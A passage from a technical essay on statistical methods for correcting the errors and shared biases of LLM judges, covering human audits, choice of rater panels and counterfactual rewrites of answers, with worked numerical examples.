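A judge's error rates can differ between systems even when it has no information about which system it is grading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) studies judges that grade AI agents by reading trajectories, the records of the agents' actions and their results. It cites an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of trajectories and 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be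 the cause, but averaging error rates across lengths is risky either way.

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successes with short trajectories, 40% of those with long ones and 10% of all failures. Half of the labelled successes have short trajectories and half have long ones, so the team estimates *q*₁ at 0.65. Agents X and Y both succeed on half their tasks, but 80% of X's successes have short trajectories, compared with 20% of Y's. The judge passes 45% of X's attempts and 30% of Y's. The correction turns these pass rates into estimated success rates of 64% and 36%, although the true rate is 50% for both agents.

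Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents with this kind of problem. A single correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never produced the right ranking in 250 runs, even with the exact average error rates. Estimating error rates for each kind of trajectory needs a lot of data. With 48 kinds and 600 labels, only 21% of the trajectories belonged to a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures.

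A random audit of each agent's own attempts worked much better. The team predicts the outcome of every attempt from the judge's verdict and the trajectory, and people label a random sample. The team then weights each gap between label and prediction by the inverse of the attempt's chance of selection, so each gap counts ten times if one attempt in ten is audited. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, because the team controls the selection. In simulations with 12% of attempts audited, the average error was about 2 points, against 8 to 19 for the correction by kind of trajectory. However, the audit needs new labels for every new agent.

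Audits can also replace the assumption that judges err independently. When Ameur and colleagues made three simulated judges' errors increasingly dependent, the average error of a label-free latent-class estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points. With a 10% audit, the average error stayed between 0.6 and 1.0 points.

mPBR has the same difficulty with new systems, because slopes fitted on one system's outputs may not hold for another's. A team can look for this without labels by fitting each system's outputs separately. But if every judge is half as responsive to long trajectories, the slopes between judges stay the same, and only labels would show the change.

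### Which people provide the labels

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but the result can depend heavily on which humans supply it. With Narayanan's two panels of summary raters, the judge agreed far better with the experts than with the crowdworkers. A better judge would not close the gap. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, the average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with the experts but stayed between 0.02 and 0.05 with the crowdworkers.

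Each crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But they seem to have rated something different from what the experts rated. Differences between the 16 AI systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variance in the crowd's, no more than chance. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the crowd's variance. A team that corrected its judge with the crowd's labels would get a precise estimate of something that doesn't distinguish the systems. The experts' ratings are also open to question, because the experts saw each other's first-round scores before rating a second time.

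Adding the experts and the crowd to the regression as methods alongside the judge avoids declaring either panel right, but it doesn't make the panels measure the same thing. On consistency, the formula for independent errors gives the judge a squared correlation with latent quality of 0.605 × 0.025 / 0.006 = 2.5, which is above the maximum of 1. mPBR would still return three positive slopes. When the panels correlate this weakly, the team should fit the judge with each panel separately and report both results.

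The analysis should also enter raters individually instead of averaging them. Suppose a judge and three people all use the same scale, and each has a signal variance of 1 and an independent error variance of 1. The people's average has an error variance of 1/3, so its Passing–Bablok slope against the judge is √(1.33/2), or 0.82. The lower noise makes the average look as if it used a narrower scale.

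*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also compares the judge with people one at a time, and warns against choosing items by how much people disagree. On disputed summaries of code, GPT-4-turbo seemed to judge content better than a person did. But when one of the human raters took the judge's place, that person showed the same advantage over the others. Items count as disputed because the raters in the comparison group disagreed on them, so anyone outside that group looks good by comparison.

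Treating people as another method avoids the mistake of taking their labels as the truth, but the comparison then can't support any claim about accuracy. To claim accuracy, the team has to decide whose judgment the score should represent and name that panel when it reports the result.

### Changing the items on purpose

Labels reveal a shared bias only if the labellers don't have it too. A planned change to the items can reveal it without labels. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, rewrite answers so that an irrelevant feature changes and the quality, ideally, does not. The same judges score both versions. For each judge,

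change in score = change in bias + change in own error,

because the quality is the same in both versions and cancels out.

Scoring more unaltered answers could never distinguish the two panels described earlier, because their scores have identical statistics. In the first panel, the judges share a bonus for confident tone, while in the second, the answers vary more in quality. If we rewrite 32 answers to lower the confidence of their tone by one unit, every judge's average score falls by about 1 in the first panel and stays the same in the second. The average change would have a standard error of only 0.11, even if each judge's own error were drawn afresh for every rewrite.

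Shin and Sala record the directions in which the judges' scores shift together, reduce the part of the scores that lies in those directions, and give less weight to sensitive judges. They tested this on 12 data sets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models, using 32 pairs for each type of change. Compared with the best existing method on each data set, their method lowered average error by 7.4% on tasks with numeric scores and raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the others. The largest reduction in error was 26.8%, on Yelp reviews. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, its accuracy was slightly lower than CARE's.

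These gains depended on labels. The rewrites needed none, but Shin and Sala used labels for 10% to 15% of each data set to choose among 12 to 53 types of change and to set the strength of the correction. They made one choice per data set from five random splits. Many of the items that influenced the choice in one split were therefore test items in another, which may overstate the gains.

A more direct test measured how far scores moved when GPT-4 added decorative formatting to answers. On a ten-point scale, the plain average of the judges moved by 0.51 and VoirDire's score by 0.30. For added references, the shifts were 0.33 and 0.23. VoirDire's score therefore still moved more than half as far as the plain average in both cases, although some of that movement may be legitimate because the rewrites sometimes also expanded the answers.

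That is also the method's main assumption. If a shorter version of an answer really is worse, its lower scores are correct, and the correction would suppress a score difference that reflects quality. The method can't find a bias that nobody thought to test, though corrections fitted to one kind of formatting kept 72% to 81% of their benefit on another.

The team could also use the same pairs with mPBR, dividing each judge's average shift by that judge's slope. If the results are equal, the judges respond to tone in proportion to their slopes, and the conversions between them hold for any mix of tones. If they differ, the slopes depend on which items the team chose.

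A team can test the slopes by deliberately changing the quality of answers. Zhu's science answers contained known points from a checklist, so a team could remove one required point from each of 100 answers. If judge A's score falls by 0.8 on average and judge B's by 0.4, B's slope against A is 0.5. Random noise averages out, so a noisy judge isn't mistaken for one that uses a wide scale, and the judges' errors needn't be independent. But this slope only describes how the judges respond to missing points. The judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* detected some kinds of overclaiming more often than others, so a judge may have a different slope for each kind of flaw.
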